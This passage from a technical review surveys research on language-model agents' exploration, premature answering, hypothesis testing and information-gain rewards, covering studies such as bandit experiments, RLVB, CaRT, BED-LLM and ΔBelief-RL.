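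Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how many options a model tries. They gave Gemma 2 models ten buttons and 50 steps, before any reinforcement learning on the task. The model with 2 billion parameters tried four buttons on average, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried six or seven. The models behaved greedily, trying hardly any new buttons after the first ten steps and keeping to the best of those they had already pressed.

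Schmied and colleagues also asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. Even when it did, it chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried (58 per cent) far more often than the one with the highest score overall (21 per cent). By the paper's definitions, the button it passed over in that 58 per cent of cases was one it had never pressed. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, its regret came close to that of UCB, so it could choose well once it had the information.

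Reinforcement learning reduced this greediness somewhat. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on the reward from each press, and regret fell for both. The smallest model tried fewer buttons after 10,000 updates than before training, but after 30,000 it tried 12 per cent more. Adding a reward of 1 during training for each press of an untried button increased the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent. PAPRIKA's bandit result also showed that training on other tasks can improve how a model chooses among buttons.

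### Does training on payoffs make a model greedier?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit problems with five options and 50 steps. At each step, the model saw how often it had tried each option and the average payoff, reasoned in writing and made a choice. The researchers compared three rewards:

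- The plain reward is the payoff of the chosen option, which includes luck.
- The regret-shaped reward removes the luck by using the options' true averages. It is $(\mu_a - \mu_{\min})/(\mu^* - \mu_{\min})$, so the best option always earns 1 and the worst always earns 0.
- The imitation reward is 1 if the model makes the choice UCB would have made and 0 otherwise.

A fourth group of models learned by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of UCB's calculations. All the rewards are given at every step, so these experiments do not test what happens when an agent receives a single score at the end.

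The researchers tested each model on 64 episodes of 300 steps, six times as long as in training. The 7-billion-parameter models had about as little regret as UCB, and the ones that learned from UCB's choices often had less. Training also carried over to problems with ten options, where the untrained model did badly.

The results for suffix failures, in which an agent stops choosing the best option altogether, were less reassuring. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had no such failures from step 150 onwards. They occurred in 4.7 per cent of episodes after training on the plain reward and 9.4 per cent after training to imitate UCB, compared with 4.7 per cent for UCB itself and 25 per cent for a purely greedy algorithm. These rates are based on 64 episodes, with models trained and tested on payoffs with normally distributed noise.

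| Training | 7B: best option chosen | 7B: failures | 3B: best option chosen | 3B: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 0 | 32.7% | 8 |
| Plain reward | 79.8% | 3 | 49.1% | 5 |
| Regret-shaped reward | 81.1% | 4 | 56.9% | 1 |
| Imitation reward | 85.7% | 6 | 71.2% | 11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 4 | 80.8% | 6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes agents more likely to give up on exploration early, but the failure counts are small. The evidence that imitation made the larger model greedier is moderate. If two agents had the same true failure rate, chance would produce a split as uneven as six to zero about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence that the plain reward had this effect is weak, because chance would produce a split as uneven as three to zero about 24 per cent of the time. The model that imitated UCB had six failures to UCB's three, a difference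 that chance would often produce.

The smaller model does not fit the conclusion well. It was already greedy before training, choosing the option with the highest average in 86 per cent of its first 50 steps, compared with 49 per cent for the larger model. With the regret-shaped reward, its failures fell from eight to one. The evidence for this improvement is about as strong as the evidence that imitation made the larger model greedier. Training on payoffs thus seems to have made the larger model, which had explored too much, greedier and the smaller model less greedy. The imitation reward produced the most failures at both sizes.

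A suffix failure is also an imperfect sign of a bad strategy. An agent that presses buttons at random never has one, yet it has very high regret. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had no suffix failures partly because it kept sampling, and it chose the best option only 63 per cent of the time. When the two best options give almost the same reward, an agent loses little by dropping the better one.

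Harder problems provide stronger evidence that greed hurts the agents. When Chen and colleagues made the payoffs noisier without widening the gaps between the options' averages, the trained agents did poorly because they gave up on options after too few tries. The model trained on the plain reward had a slight advantage on these problems.

### A formula that never looks back

The written reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter imitator shows how it could abandon an option for good. In 98 per cent of its responses, it used a formula close to UCB's but with a different bonus:

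$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N_t(a)+1)}{N_t(a)}}$$

Unlike UCB, the learned formula does not include the step number $t$. UCB's bonus for a neglected option grows as the episode goes on, so the algorithm eventually returns to it, whereas the learned bonus stays the same until the agent tries the option again.

Suppose there are two options and $C$ is 0.5. The better option was unlucky and has an average of 0.2 after two tries, while the other keeps averaging 0.8. UCB tries the better option again at around step 70. With the learned formula, the better option's score stays at 0.57, so the agent never tries it again.

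Chen and colleagues suggest that imitation led to this because UCB becomes greedier as it learns. In its first 50 steps, UCB already picked the option with the highest average reward 83 per cent of the time, so an agent could collect most of the imitation reward by doing only that. The correct formula appeared early in training, but the model often got the arithmetic wrong, so training apparently penalised using the formula. The finished agent still made mistakes, and in one printed example it left out the square root in three of its five bonuses.

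Another possible cause is the discount. With the plain and regret-shaped rewards, each turn of delay reduced a reward's value by 5 per cent, so a reward 50 turns away counted for 8 per cent of an immediate one. This favours quick rewards. Some of the greedy behaviour may therefore come from the discount and the short training episodes rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Guessing while several answers remain

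Outside bandit problems, the clearest evidence of early answers comes from Sin and colleagues, who call such agents lazy. In one of their games, the agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted two of four cups without finding the cylinder, the two remaining cups are equally likely to hide it, and lifting one more would show which one does. Untrained models often guess at this point, even when they have just written that the cylinder could be under either cup.

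The researchers could measure this precisely because the simulator has the rules of each game and can calculate the exact probability of every answer given what the agent has seen. They counted an answer as premature if the most probable answer still had a probability below 0.95. Further steps cost very little in these games, so this standard is close to the cost-based one wherever another step would give the agent more evidence.

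They tested their three small models on games like those used in training, on puzzles in which the agent sees a picture through a small moving window, and on search tasks in simulated kitchens. The kitchen tasks have no exact probabilities, so an answer in those tasks counted as premature if the agent gave it before seeing everything the task required. The table combines the results from all three sets of tasks. RLVB is the paper's own training method.

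| Model | Training | Answered too early | Right, with enough evidence | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 69.0% | 17.8% | 9.6% |
| | Outcome reward (GRPO) | 72.0% | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| | RLVB | 39.3% | 40.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 86.3% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| | Outcome reward (GRPO) | 88.6% | 9.3% | 0.6% |
| | RLVB | 40.4% | 36.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 84.5% | 11.8% | 1.2% |
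| | Outcome reward (GRPO) | 84.7% | 11.2% | 1.3% |
| | RLVB | 42.0% | 34.2% | 9.2% |

The models had the habit of answering early before training, and outcome reward did not remove it. A correct guess earned as much reward as a well-supported answer. By the end of training, between 19 and 53 per cent of GRPO's groups gave no learning signal because every rollout in the group had the same reward. Training lasted at most 50 updates, so the experiment does not show what a much longer run would do.

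Prompting the model to think again only partly solved the problem. When the software around the agent rejected its first answer and prompted it to check whether the evidence was sufficient, accuracy rose by 6 to 11 percentage points in the kitchens but by less than 2 points on the other two sets. In the cups game and two similar games, the untrained models nearly always repeated their answer.

RLVB, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, rewards the decision to stop or continue. A program that knows the exact probabilities, called the teacher, looks ahead and compares the value of answering now, $V_{\text{answer}}$, with the value of gathering more evidence, $V_{\text{step}}$. It would answer with probability

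$$p_{\text{answer}} = \sigma\left(\frac{V_{\text{answer}} - V_{\text{step}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ sets how sharply the teacher prefers the better choice. The agent's reward for a turn is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have taken the same action. With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0. Naming one scores −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there, while an outcome reward would pay for that guess half the time.

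The method samples several possible next turns from the same point in an episode and reinforces those with above-average scores. It doesn't need a model to judge the turns, and the reward doesn't depend on the line in which the agent states its belief.

After this training, accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points on average. The sharpest change was that the agents acted more consistently with their own stated beliefs. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent had just named several possible answers, untrained models still answered in 3 to 68 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. The trained agents did so in 0.1 to 2.2 per cent.

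Training did not make the agents better at investigating. Each of their steps yielded about as much evidence as a step by the untrained model, and their stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate. In games where an agent kept investigating after naming a single answer, it mostly rechecked that answer. Wrong answers given with sufficient evidence rose from 2–4 per cent of episodes to 10–15 per cent, because the trained agents more often had all the evidence they needed but misread it.

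RLVB therefore helps most where continuing to act reveals new information. Accuracy rose by 35 points on the cups game and by 51 on a similar lamps game, but did not rise on Minesweeper, where most of these agents' steps revealed almost nothing. The method also requires a simulator with known rules, so developers could not apply it directly to a customer conversation. The gains in the kitchens, which the agents never saw in training, suggest that the habit of waiting for evidence can carry over to tasks where nobody can calculate the probabilities.

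In a test with Qwen3-VL-4B, rewarding the agent only for stating accurate beliefs left its accuracy on the training games unchanged at 24.6 per cent and lowered it on the other two sets. An agent can correctly state that several answers remain possible and still pick one.

### Knowing the better action and not taking it

Schmied and colleagues found the same gap in the model that calculated the right button and pressed another. Both findings rely on what the model wrote. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this gap in the model's hidden states, which are its internal activity. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion.

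In one task, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid and sees only the cells next to it. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula that uses the agent's hidden states to predict how good each move is, and compared the move it rated highest with the one the agent chose. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, the probe picked a best move and the agent did not. The reverse was rare. In WebShop, a simulated store, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 40 to 44 per cent of comparisons between products, and the reverse happened in 8 to 13 per cent.

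A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these figures do not prove that the agents had judged the moves correctly and then ignored their judgement. Luo and colleagues therefore tried changing the hidden states. Pushing them in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect. It worked better to measure how hidden states normally differ between good and bad options, and add that difference in favour of the option the probe rated best. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success on the grid from 14 to 30 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 59 to 68 per cent. In the store, all three models earned more.

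These results support the view that some poor choices come from failing to use information rather than from lacking it. They provide less evidence about exploration, because the researchers judged each move on the grid by the shortest route on the map seen so far, treating unseen cells as free. A move therefore earned no credit for revealing something new. The researchers also did no further training, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning would narrow or widen the gap.

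### Is an early decision necessarily a mistake?

Hidden states might also show when an agent commits to an answer. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested a measure they call representational commitment. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer each of 100 questions ten times using a search tool, then calculated how similar its hidden states at the fourth step were across the ten runs of each question.

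Greater similarity went with less variation in the number of steps (a correlation of −0.35), but much of this came from runs that had found the same documents. The overlap in what the runs had read was a better predictor, at −0.63, and once the researchers controlled for it, similarity was no longer a reliable predictor. On the harder half of the questions, there was no link between similarity and variation even without this control.

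Steadiness also did not indicate whether an answer was correct. The model got 64 questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten. Average similarity was 0.90 for the questions it usually got right and 0.93 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability rather than error, and cannot show that an agent committed too soon.

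Telling the agent to commit had no clear benefit either. Its behaviour was 28 per cent less variable with an instruction to settle on a strategy at the third step than with filler text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the instruction, 90.2 per cent with the filler and 92.3 per cent with no added text.

An agent that commits to an answer early may already have found the correct one. Sin and colleagues could calculate from the rules of their games whether more evidence would have helped. In a search task, the closest equivalent is to make the agent keep searching and see whether its answers improve.

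### Stopping too late

Agents also fail by not stopping. In WebShop, Luo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model had a lower average reward than their 7-billion-parameter model (0.29 compared with 0.51). The larger model often browsed until it reached the 15-step limit without buying anything, and so received no reward. Doubling the limit to 30 steps did not close the gap.

Training an agent not to guess can also keep it from answering at all. On games related to its training, RLVB increased the share of episodes that ended without an answer from 7 to 19 per cent, and nearly all of these episodes were in Minesweeper. The agents kept taking steps after those steps had stopped producing evidence. One reason is that the reward penalizes an early answer heavily but an unnecessary step only slightly.

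*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats stopping as a separate skill. In its medical task, one model questions a simulated patient. After every reply, a second model, with 3 billion parameters, decides whether the conversation has produced enough information. When the second model ends the conversation, a third makes the diagnosis. Before training, the second model rarely ended the conversation, however much the patient had revealed.

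Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good and bad stopping points made the model more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. The model could learn this shortcut because longer conversations usually contain more information.

CaRT removes the shortcut by training on matched pairs of conversations. The researchers looked for conversations in which one question and its reply raised the diagnosing model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled these "stop". To make the other half of each pair, they replaced that last exchange with one that left the success rate below 30 per cent, and labelled the result "continue". The two versions have the same number of turns and differ only in whether the last exchange contains the crucial fact. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each decision for the model to learn from.

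After training on the pairs, the model's tendency to stop asking questions rose sharply when the decisive fact appeared. Its stopping decisions also led to more correct diagnoses than a fixed rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. This advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in the training. On those conditions, the untrained model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the fixed rule.

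The benefit of the written explanations is less certain. On 102 conversations, half with the crucial fact and half without, the untrained model made the right decision 57 per cent of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 85 per cent without explanations, but only to 66 per cent with them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without explanations overfitted to this kind of example. As evidence, they report that a simple classifier separated new conversations better using the hidden states of the model trained with explanations, though this test covered only about 30 conversations.

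The researchers also continued training with GRPO, giving the model a reward of 1 for a correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for a wrong one. The medical results remained strong, but conversations became longer. When the task was to decide when to stop reasoning about a math problem, this extra training lengthened the reasoning without improving the answers.

CaRT addresses when an agent should stop but not what it should ask, and the two decisions depend on each other. An agent whose next question is likely to be poor gains little by continuing, so it may be right to stop at a point where a better questioner should go on. The gap in questioning ability can be large. In Minesweeper, the teacher in Sin and colleagues' study could gather enough evidence to answer on 83 per cent of boards, while the trained agents rarely gathered enough and answered in only 3 to 16 per cent of episodes.

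## Do agents test their hypotheses or only confirm them?

An agent that keeps investigating still learns little if it chooses only tests whose results it can predict. The standard example is a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, the experimenter said whether it fitted. The rule was simply that each number was larger than the one before.

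Suppose a participant believes the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8-10-12. The reply is "yes", but it would be the same under both the participant's rule and the real one. The triple 1-2-3 fits only the real rule, so a "yes" proves the guess wrong. If the two rules are equally likely, the expected information gain is zero for 8-10-12 and 1 bit for 1-2-3.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. Six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first attempt. On average, these six had tried 1.79 triples that did not fit their current guess for every triple that did, compared with 0.24 for the other participants.

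A triple that fits the guess can refute it, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987. If the guess is "any rising numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers rising by two", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no". A triple that breaks the guess can be useless, since 9-5-1 gets a "no" under both rules. A good test gets different replies under different plausible rules. Counting the tests that break the guess is a reasonable substitute for counting good tests only when the real rule tends to be broader than the guess.

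### How often models try to refute their guesses

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) turned Wason's experiment into a game for language models. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 79-43-31 fits "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess, then tests a triple and is told whether it fits the hidden rule. It gets no feedback on its guesses. The game counts as solved if any guess was right, even if the model later dropped it.

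The researchers ran 80 test games with each of eight models, three of which played both with and without written reasoning. They also tried Think-in-Opposites, a prompt to pick a feature of the last example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The table gives, for some of the models, the share of tests that violated the model's current guess and the share of games solved.

| Model | Reasoning | Tests that broke the guess | Solved | Same, with Think-in-Opposites | Solved |
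|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 26% | 6% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 13% | 21% | 26% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33% | 33% | 39% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 12% | 41% | 35% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | Off | 20% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| QwQ-32B | On | 27% | 50% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 40% | 73% | 43% | 78% |

With the ordinary prompt, every model chose more tests that fitted its guess than tests that didn't. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its first guess, so none of its tests led it to the correct rule.

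Across models and prompts, agents that ran a higher share of guess-breaking tests solved more games. General ability may explain part of this link, because a stronger model could be better at both choosing tests and working out rules. Reasoning also raised the success of all three Qwen3 models but made them test their guesses less. Within individual models, four of the six reasoning models broke their guesses more often in solved games than in unsolved ones, but the two smallest did the opposite.

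Jhaveri and colleagues gave three reasoning models a list of the rules that fitted the first triple and said that all were equally likely. With the ordinary prompt, 50 per cent of the tests Qwen3-32B chose were guess-breaking, compared with 12 per cent without the list. These games allowed only four tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models often fail to challenge a guess because they have not come up with an alternative. Think-in-Opposites raised the share to 67 per cent, but success rose only from 77 to 79 per cent. Choosing guess-breaking tests more often may therefore add little once a model is considering the alternatives.

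The researchers also adapted a second prompt from human studies, Dual-Goal, which asks for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. Averaged over both prompts, the reasoning models' success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent. For models without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate by 6 percentage points and Dual-Goal lowered it by 6.

### Learning the habit by imitation

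Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to behave as if they had received the Think-in-Opposites prompt. They recorded 72,000 test turns that a model produced with the prompt, including turns from unsolved games, and trained a model to write the same text without the prompt. This is distillation by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so the model learns to copy examples of testing without being rewarded for finding the rule.

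After learning from its own prompted games, Qwen3-32B solved 64 per cent of games without the prompt, up from 41 per cent. Qwen3-8B rose from 21 to 35 per cent, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance, but it reached 59 per cent when it learned from the larger model's prompted games. The test rules were new, though some closely resembled the training rules: for example, the models trained on "all end with 6" and were tested on "all end with 1".

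The Blicket test, which psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children, is a more demanding check. The agent places objects on a machine and sees whether it turns on. Some of the objects are blickets, and in this version a hidden rule requires at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one to turn on the machine. If an agent already knows that objects 0 and 2 work together and believes both are needed, it learns more from trying object 0 alone than from trying the pair again.

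The habit carried over clearly only in the larger model, Qwen3-32B. After distillation, it solved 77 per cent of 192 Blicket games, up from 57 per cent before training. The original model did better still, at 86 per cent, when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the Blicket test. Qwen3-8B rose from 32 to 34 per cent, which was well within chance, and reached 38 per cent when it learned from the larger model, which could also be chance.

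### Calculating the best test before asking

Thinking in opposites is a rule of thumb. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, instead have the agent estimate the expected information gain of several questions and ask the best one. The name refers to Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing experiments by how much they should reveal. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and repeats these steps before every question:

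1. The model lists possible answers and discards any that conflict with earlier replies. The rest get equal probability.
2. It proposes a varied set of questions.
3. For every question and possible answer, it predicts how likely each reply would be.
4. The software calculates each question's expected information gain from these predictions and asks the question with the highest value.

In the paper's illustration, the secret is a celebrity, and the agent knows he is a man born in the twentieth century. The reply to "Is he European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the agent knew who he was, so the question is expected to provide 0.80 bits of information about his identity. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but asking is expected to provide only 0.01 bits, because knowing who he is hardly helps to predict the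 reply and would leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on games of twenty questions about animals, celebrities and things. The averages below cover all 18 combinations of model and category, with the same model asking and answering the questions.

| How the agent chose its questions | Success |
|---|---|
| Asked directly | 30% |
| Reasoned in writing, then asked | 40% |
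| Picked from the proposed questions by its own judgement | 39% |
| Picked the question with the least predictable reply | 58% |
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| BED-LLM without discarding contradicted answers | 27% |

The last row shows that the method depends on a sound list of possible answers. When the agent calculated information gain from beliefs that conflicted with earlier replies, it did no better than an agent that simply asked questions.

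The calculation can also mislead when the list of possible rules omits the correct one, as the 2-4-6 game shows. If the list contains both "even numbers rising by two" and "any rising numbers", the calculation ranks 1-2-3 above 8-10-12 as a test, without any instruction to seek refutation. But if every rule on the list requires even numbers, all of them predict a "no" to 1-2-3, so the most useful test appears worthless.

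### Training the choice into the model

BED-LLM is slow because it repeats this work at every turn. With 15 possible answers and 15 candidate questions, the model needs up to 225 predictions before each question it asks. Amortized experimental design does the calculations during training instead, so the trained agent can choose a question without them.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to play twenty questions. Their method, ASIG, adds a reward for expected information gain to an outcome reward and a turn penalty. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled, while the larger model's rose by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG and BED-LLM each did better in two of the four comparisons, but BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long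 per game. The experiments did not separate the effects of the two rewards.

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) removed the outcome reward. Their method, AR-BED, trains a small Gemma 4 model to reason in writing and then ask a question. Unlike ASIG, which relies on the agent's own list of possible answers and its predictions of the replies, AR-BED uses a fixed list of 200 animals and has GPT-5 estimate how likely the reply is to be "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each one.

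Training starts from 1,200 positions in games that GPT-5 played. From each position, the model writes eight pieces of reasoning, each followed by a question. The reward for a question is its expected information gain over the animals still possible, calculated from GPT-5's estimates. GRPO then reinforces the higher-scoring questions and the reasoning that led to them.

The reward averages over all animals and replies, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as an unlucky one. An agent that guesses the zebra when sixteen animals are equally likely gets 0.34 bits whether or not it is right. Kriz and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded for the information each reply actually gave. It solved 34 per cent of games with animals it had not trained on, while the version with the averaged reward solved 43 per cent. On celebrities, the version rewarded for actual information did better,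 solving 23 per cent of games compared with 17 per cent.

AR-BED also beat the researchers' own runs of BED-LLM and ASIG on most categories, and took far less computing time.

| | BED-LLM | ASIG | AR-BED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the possible answers | The agent | The agent | A fixed list |
| Source of the predicted replies | The agent | The agent | GPT-5 |
| Time per training step | No training | 136 seconds | 47 seconds |
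| Time per game | 2,376 seconds | – | 39 seconds |

The comparison favours AR-BED because it learned from GPT-5's predictions, which are probably better than a small model's own, and because the researchers ran ASIG without its outcome reward. BED-LLM helped the Gemma model only modestly, but in the original study it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on animals from 8 to 63 per cent. The two studies' success rates are not comparable, because Choudhury and colleagues asked the agent for its best answer outside the game, whereas AR-BED had to name the target in one of its 20 questions.

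A fixed list can also leave out the alternatives that matter. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward. Success on animals in general fell from 41 to 17 per cent, and the model did worse even when the secret animal was a mammal.

Rewarding a model only for the information its next question yields can also discourage a useful first step. The researchers built a small game with 32 diseases in which one test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which of the other tests will work. A 0.6-billion-parameter model rewarded for information gained over two steps learned to run that test first. After five tests, the evidence it had gathered was enough to identify the disease in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a model rewarded for one step at a time. In the game of twenty questions, looking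 further ahead brought only small gains.

For MediQ, the researchers trained a separate model on twenty-questions games about diseases. This model asked the patient five questions, and GPT-5 then made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent in dermatology and from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent in specialties not covered in training. The gains amount to nine more correct diagnoses in 187 cases, which is modest evidence that the skill transfers.

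### Can outcome reward alone teach falsification?

There is little direct evidence that multi-turn reinforcement learning can teach agents to test their hypotheses rather than only confirm them. Several studies train agents on hidden-rule tasks with outcome reward, but a higher score does not show that an agent chose better tests. The same problem applies to PAPRIKA's cellular automata and Mastermind tasks.

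The closest experiment is in *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The agent draws a path across a grid under rules it has to discover, and the game marks the squares where a submitted path breaks a rule. Training with outcome reward raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on new rules from 2.1 to 5.4, on a scale where 100 roughly matches the efficiency of human players. A 9-billion-parameter model did not improve. The larger model also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four other discovery benchmarks, two of which are versions of the 2-4-6 game.

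The gain on other benchmarks suggests that the model learned something general, but not necessarily how to test a hypothesis. Before training, giving the 27-billion-parameter model the rules of a set of practice games raised its score only from 8.0 to 10.1. The same help raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 59.9 to 97.8. The smaller model therefore struggled mainly to carry out a solution, and outcome reward may have improved its execution more than its experiments. Ning and colleagues also tried assigning credit based on which hypotheses remained possible after each action, but this brought no further gain.

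Chen and Lu (2026), in *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to infer hidden rules from another agent's past actions, using task scores as the reward. The model's advice raised agents' scores by 14 to 19 points on average across five text-based tasks. This is evidence that outcome reward can improve how a model interprets failures, which is a different skill from designing a test that might produce a failure.

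A controlled experiment shows when outcome reward teaches an agent to abandon a belief. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on simple games. In most games a key opens a chest four times in five, but in a few the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If 5 per cent of locks have changed, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a changed lock is 21 per cent after the key fails once and 57 per cent after it fails twice. The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

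Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two, close to the Bayesian probabilities. Outcome reward lowered the first figure to 10 per cent, when it was better to wait, and raised the second to 77 per cent, when it was better to switch. Outcome reward therefore does not always make agents stubborn, although the rise in belief consistency on MediQ might suggest that it does.

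The result reversed when the earlier training games rarely showed a switch in time. When at most one in every 232 decisions after two failures was a switch, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and the hammer became even rarer. The number of rollout groups expected to contain at least one winning switch predicted which runs would succeed. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of success. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

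These agents did not have to design a test, because every attempt to open the chest also tested the key. In the 2-4-6 game, a model has to choose a triple that it expects to break the rule. Even the reasoning model that did this least often did it about one time in eight, so outcome reward would have examples to reinforce, provided the model also uses the surprising replies well enough to win. But when it wins, GRPO gives the same credit to 8-10-12, which only confirmed the model's guess, as to the 1-2-3 that exposed the mistake, so learning which test mattered would take many games.

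## Does rewarding each informative question work better?

An agent that rarely uses replies learns slowly from outcome reward, because asking informative questions hardly changes its results. In the toy model of self-locking, which has two candidates, an agent that uses one reply in ten needs about 800 games with an informative question and 800 without one before the difference in results can be distinguished from chance. If training can also measure how each reply changes the agent's belief in the true answer, about 36 games of each kind are enough. This is because an informative question raises that belief from one half to certainty one time in ten, while an uninformative question never changes it.

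Three methods reward turns for this kind of progress. ΔBelief-RL (Auzina and colleagues) measures the model's own probability for the true answer. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces IGPO, a method for search agents that also uses the model's own probabilities. ECHO (Nath and colleagues) counts the candidates that a reply rules out. AReW and T3 also redirect credit between turns, but they rely on labels and cut-offs instead of measuring how much each turn achieved.

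### A reward for a rising belief

To measure belief in twenty questions, ΔBelief-RL adds the words "Is the secret" to the conversation and reads off the probability that the model would continue with the true word. The progress made in turn $t$ is the log-ratio of this probability after and before the turn:

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{b_{t+1}(s^*)}{b_t(s^*)}$$

For a perfect reasoner, the average of $\Delta_t$ over all possible secrets equals the expected information gain of the question.

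The reward for a turn is the outcome reward plus $\lambda \max(\Delta_t, 0)$, minus any penalties. The outcome reward is 2 for every turn of a winning game. In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. If the logarithm is natural, halving the candidates adds about 0.07, which is slightly more than the turn penalty and far less than the 2 for a win.

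The advantage compares the reward of turn $t$ in rollout $i$ with the rewards of the same turn in the other rollouts for that word:

$$A_t^i = \frac{r_t^i - \mathrm{mean}(r_t^1,\dots,r_t^G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_t^1,\dots,r_t^G)}$$

The small belief reward matters most when every rollout in a group fails. The outcome rewards are then equal, so differences in belief largely determine the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. Auzina and colleagues used groups of sixteen rollouts. If the agent finds a word in 5 per cent of games, all sixteen rollouts fail 44 per cent of the time. GRPO with outcome reward alone would learn nothing from those groups.

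Before using the signal for training, the researchers checked that it tracked progress. They had their models read games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The models' belief in the secret word rose on average during a game, and it rose more in games that DeepSeek won. In a second test, an agent drafted eight questions at every turn, the simulator answered them all, and the software kept the one that raised belief most. This improved the success rate at three model sizes. Some of the improvement may come from luck, because eight drafts also give the agent eight chances per turn to name the word.

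### Results in twenty questions

Before training, the model with 1.7 billion parameters won no games and the one with 4 billion won 5 per cent. The researchers first trained both to imitate 8,918 turns of play by Gemini 2.0 Flash, then trained them on 1,000 secret words with either ΔBelief-RL or StarPO. StarPO used an outcome reward and gave every turn of a rollout the same advantage. The table shows success rates on 433 other words, for a single attempt and for at least one success in eight attempts.

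| Training | 1.7B, one attempt | 1.7B, eight attempts | 4B, one attempt | 4B, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.0% | 32.0% | 13.3% | 36.9% |
| Then StarPO | 16.5% | 45.7% | 24.4% | 59.1% |
| Then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 53.1% | 33.7% | 64.0% |

ΔBelief-RL led StarPO by 8.3 percentage points at the smaller size and 9.4 at the larger. (The paper's appendix gives 35.7 per cent instead of 33.7 for the larger agent.) Both methods included a turn penalty, so a preference for short games alone does not explain the gap. But unlike StarPO, ΔBelief-RL adds a reward for belief and compares rollouts turn by turn, and the results don't separate the effects of these two changes. The loophole that lets an agent pack several guesses into one question could also inflate these scores.

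During training, ΔBelief-RL reduced repeated questions and game length faster than StarPO did. At the larger model size, the agent's belief in the secret word also rose more steeply over a game under ΔBelief-RL than under StarPO. At the smaller size, belief rose at about the same rate under both methods and after imitation alone, but the ΔBelief-RL agent won more games. Faster growth in measured belief therefore can't fully explain the method's success.

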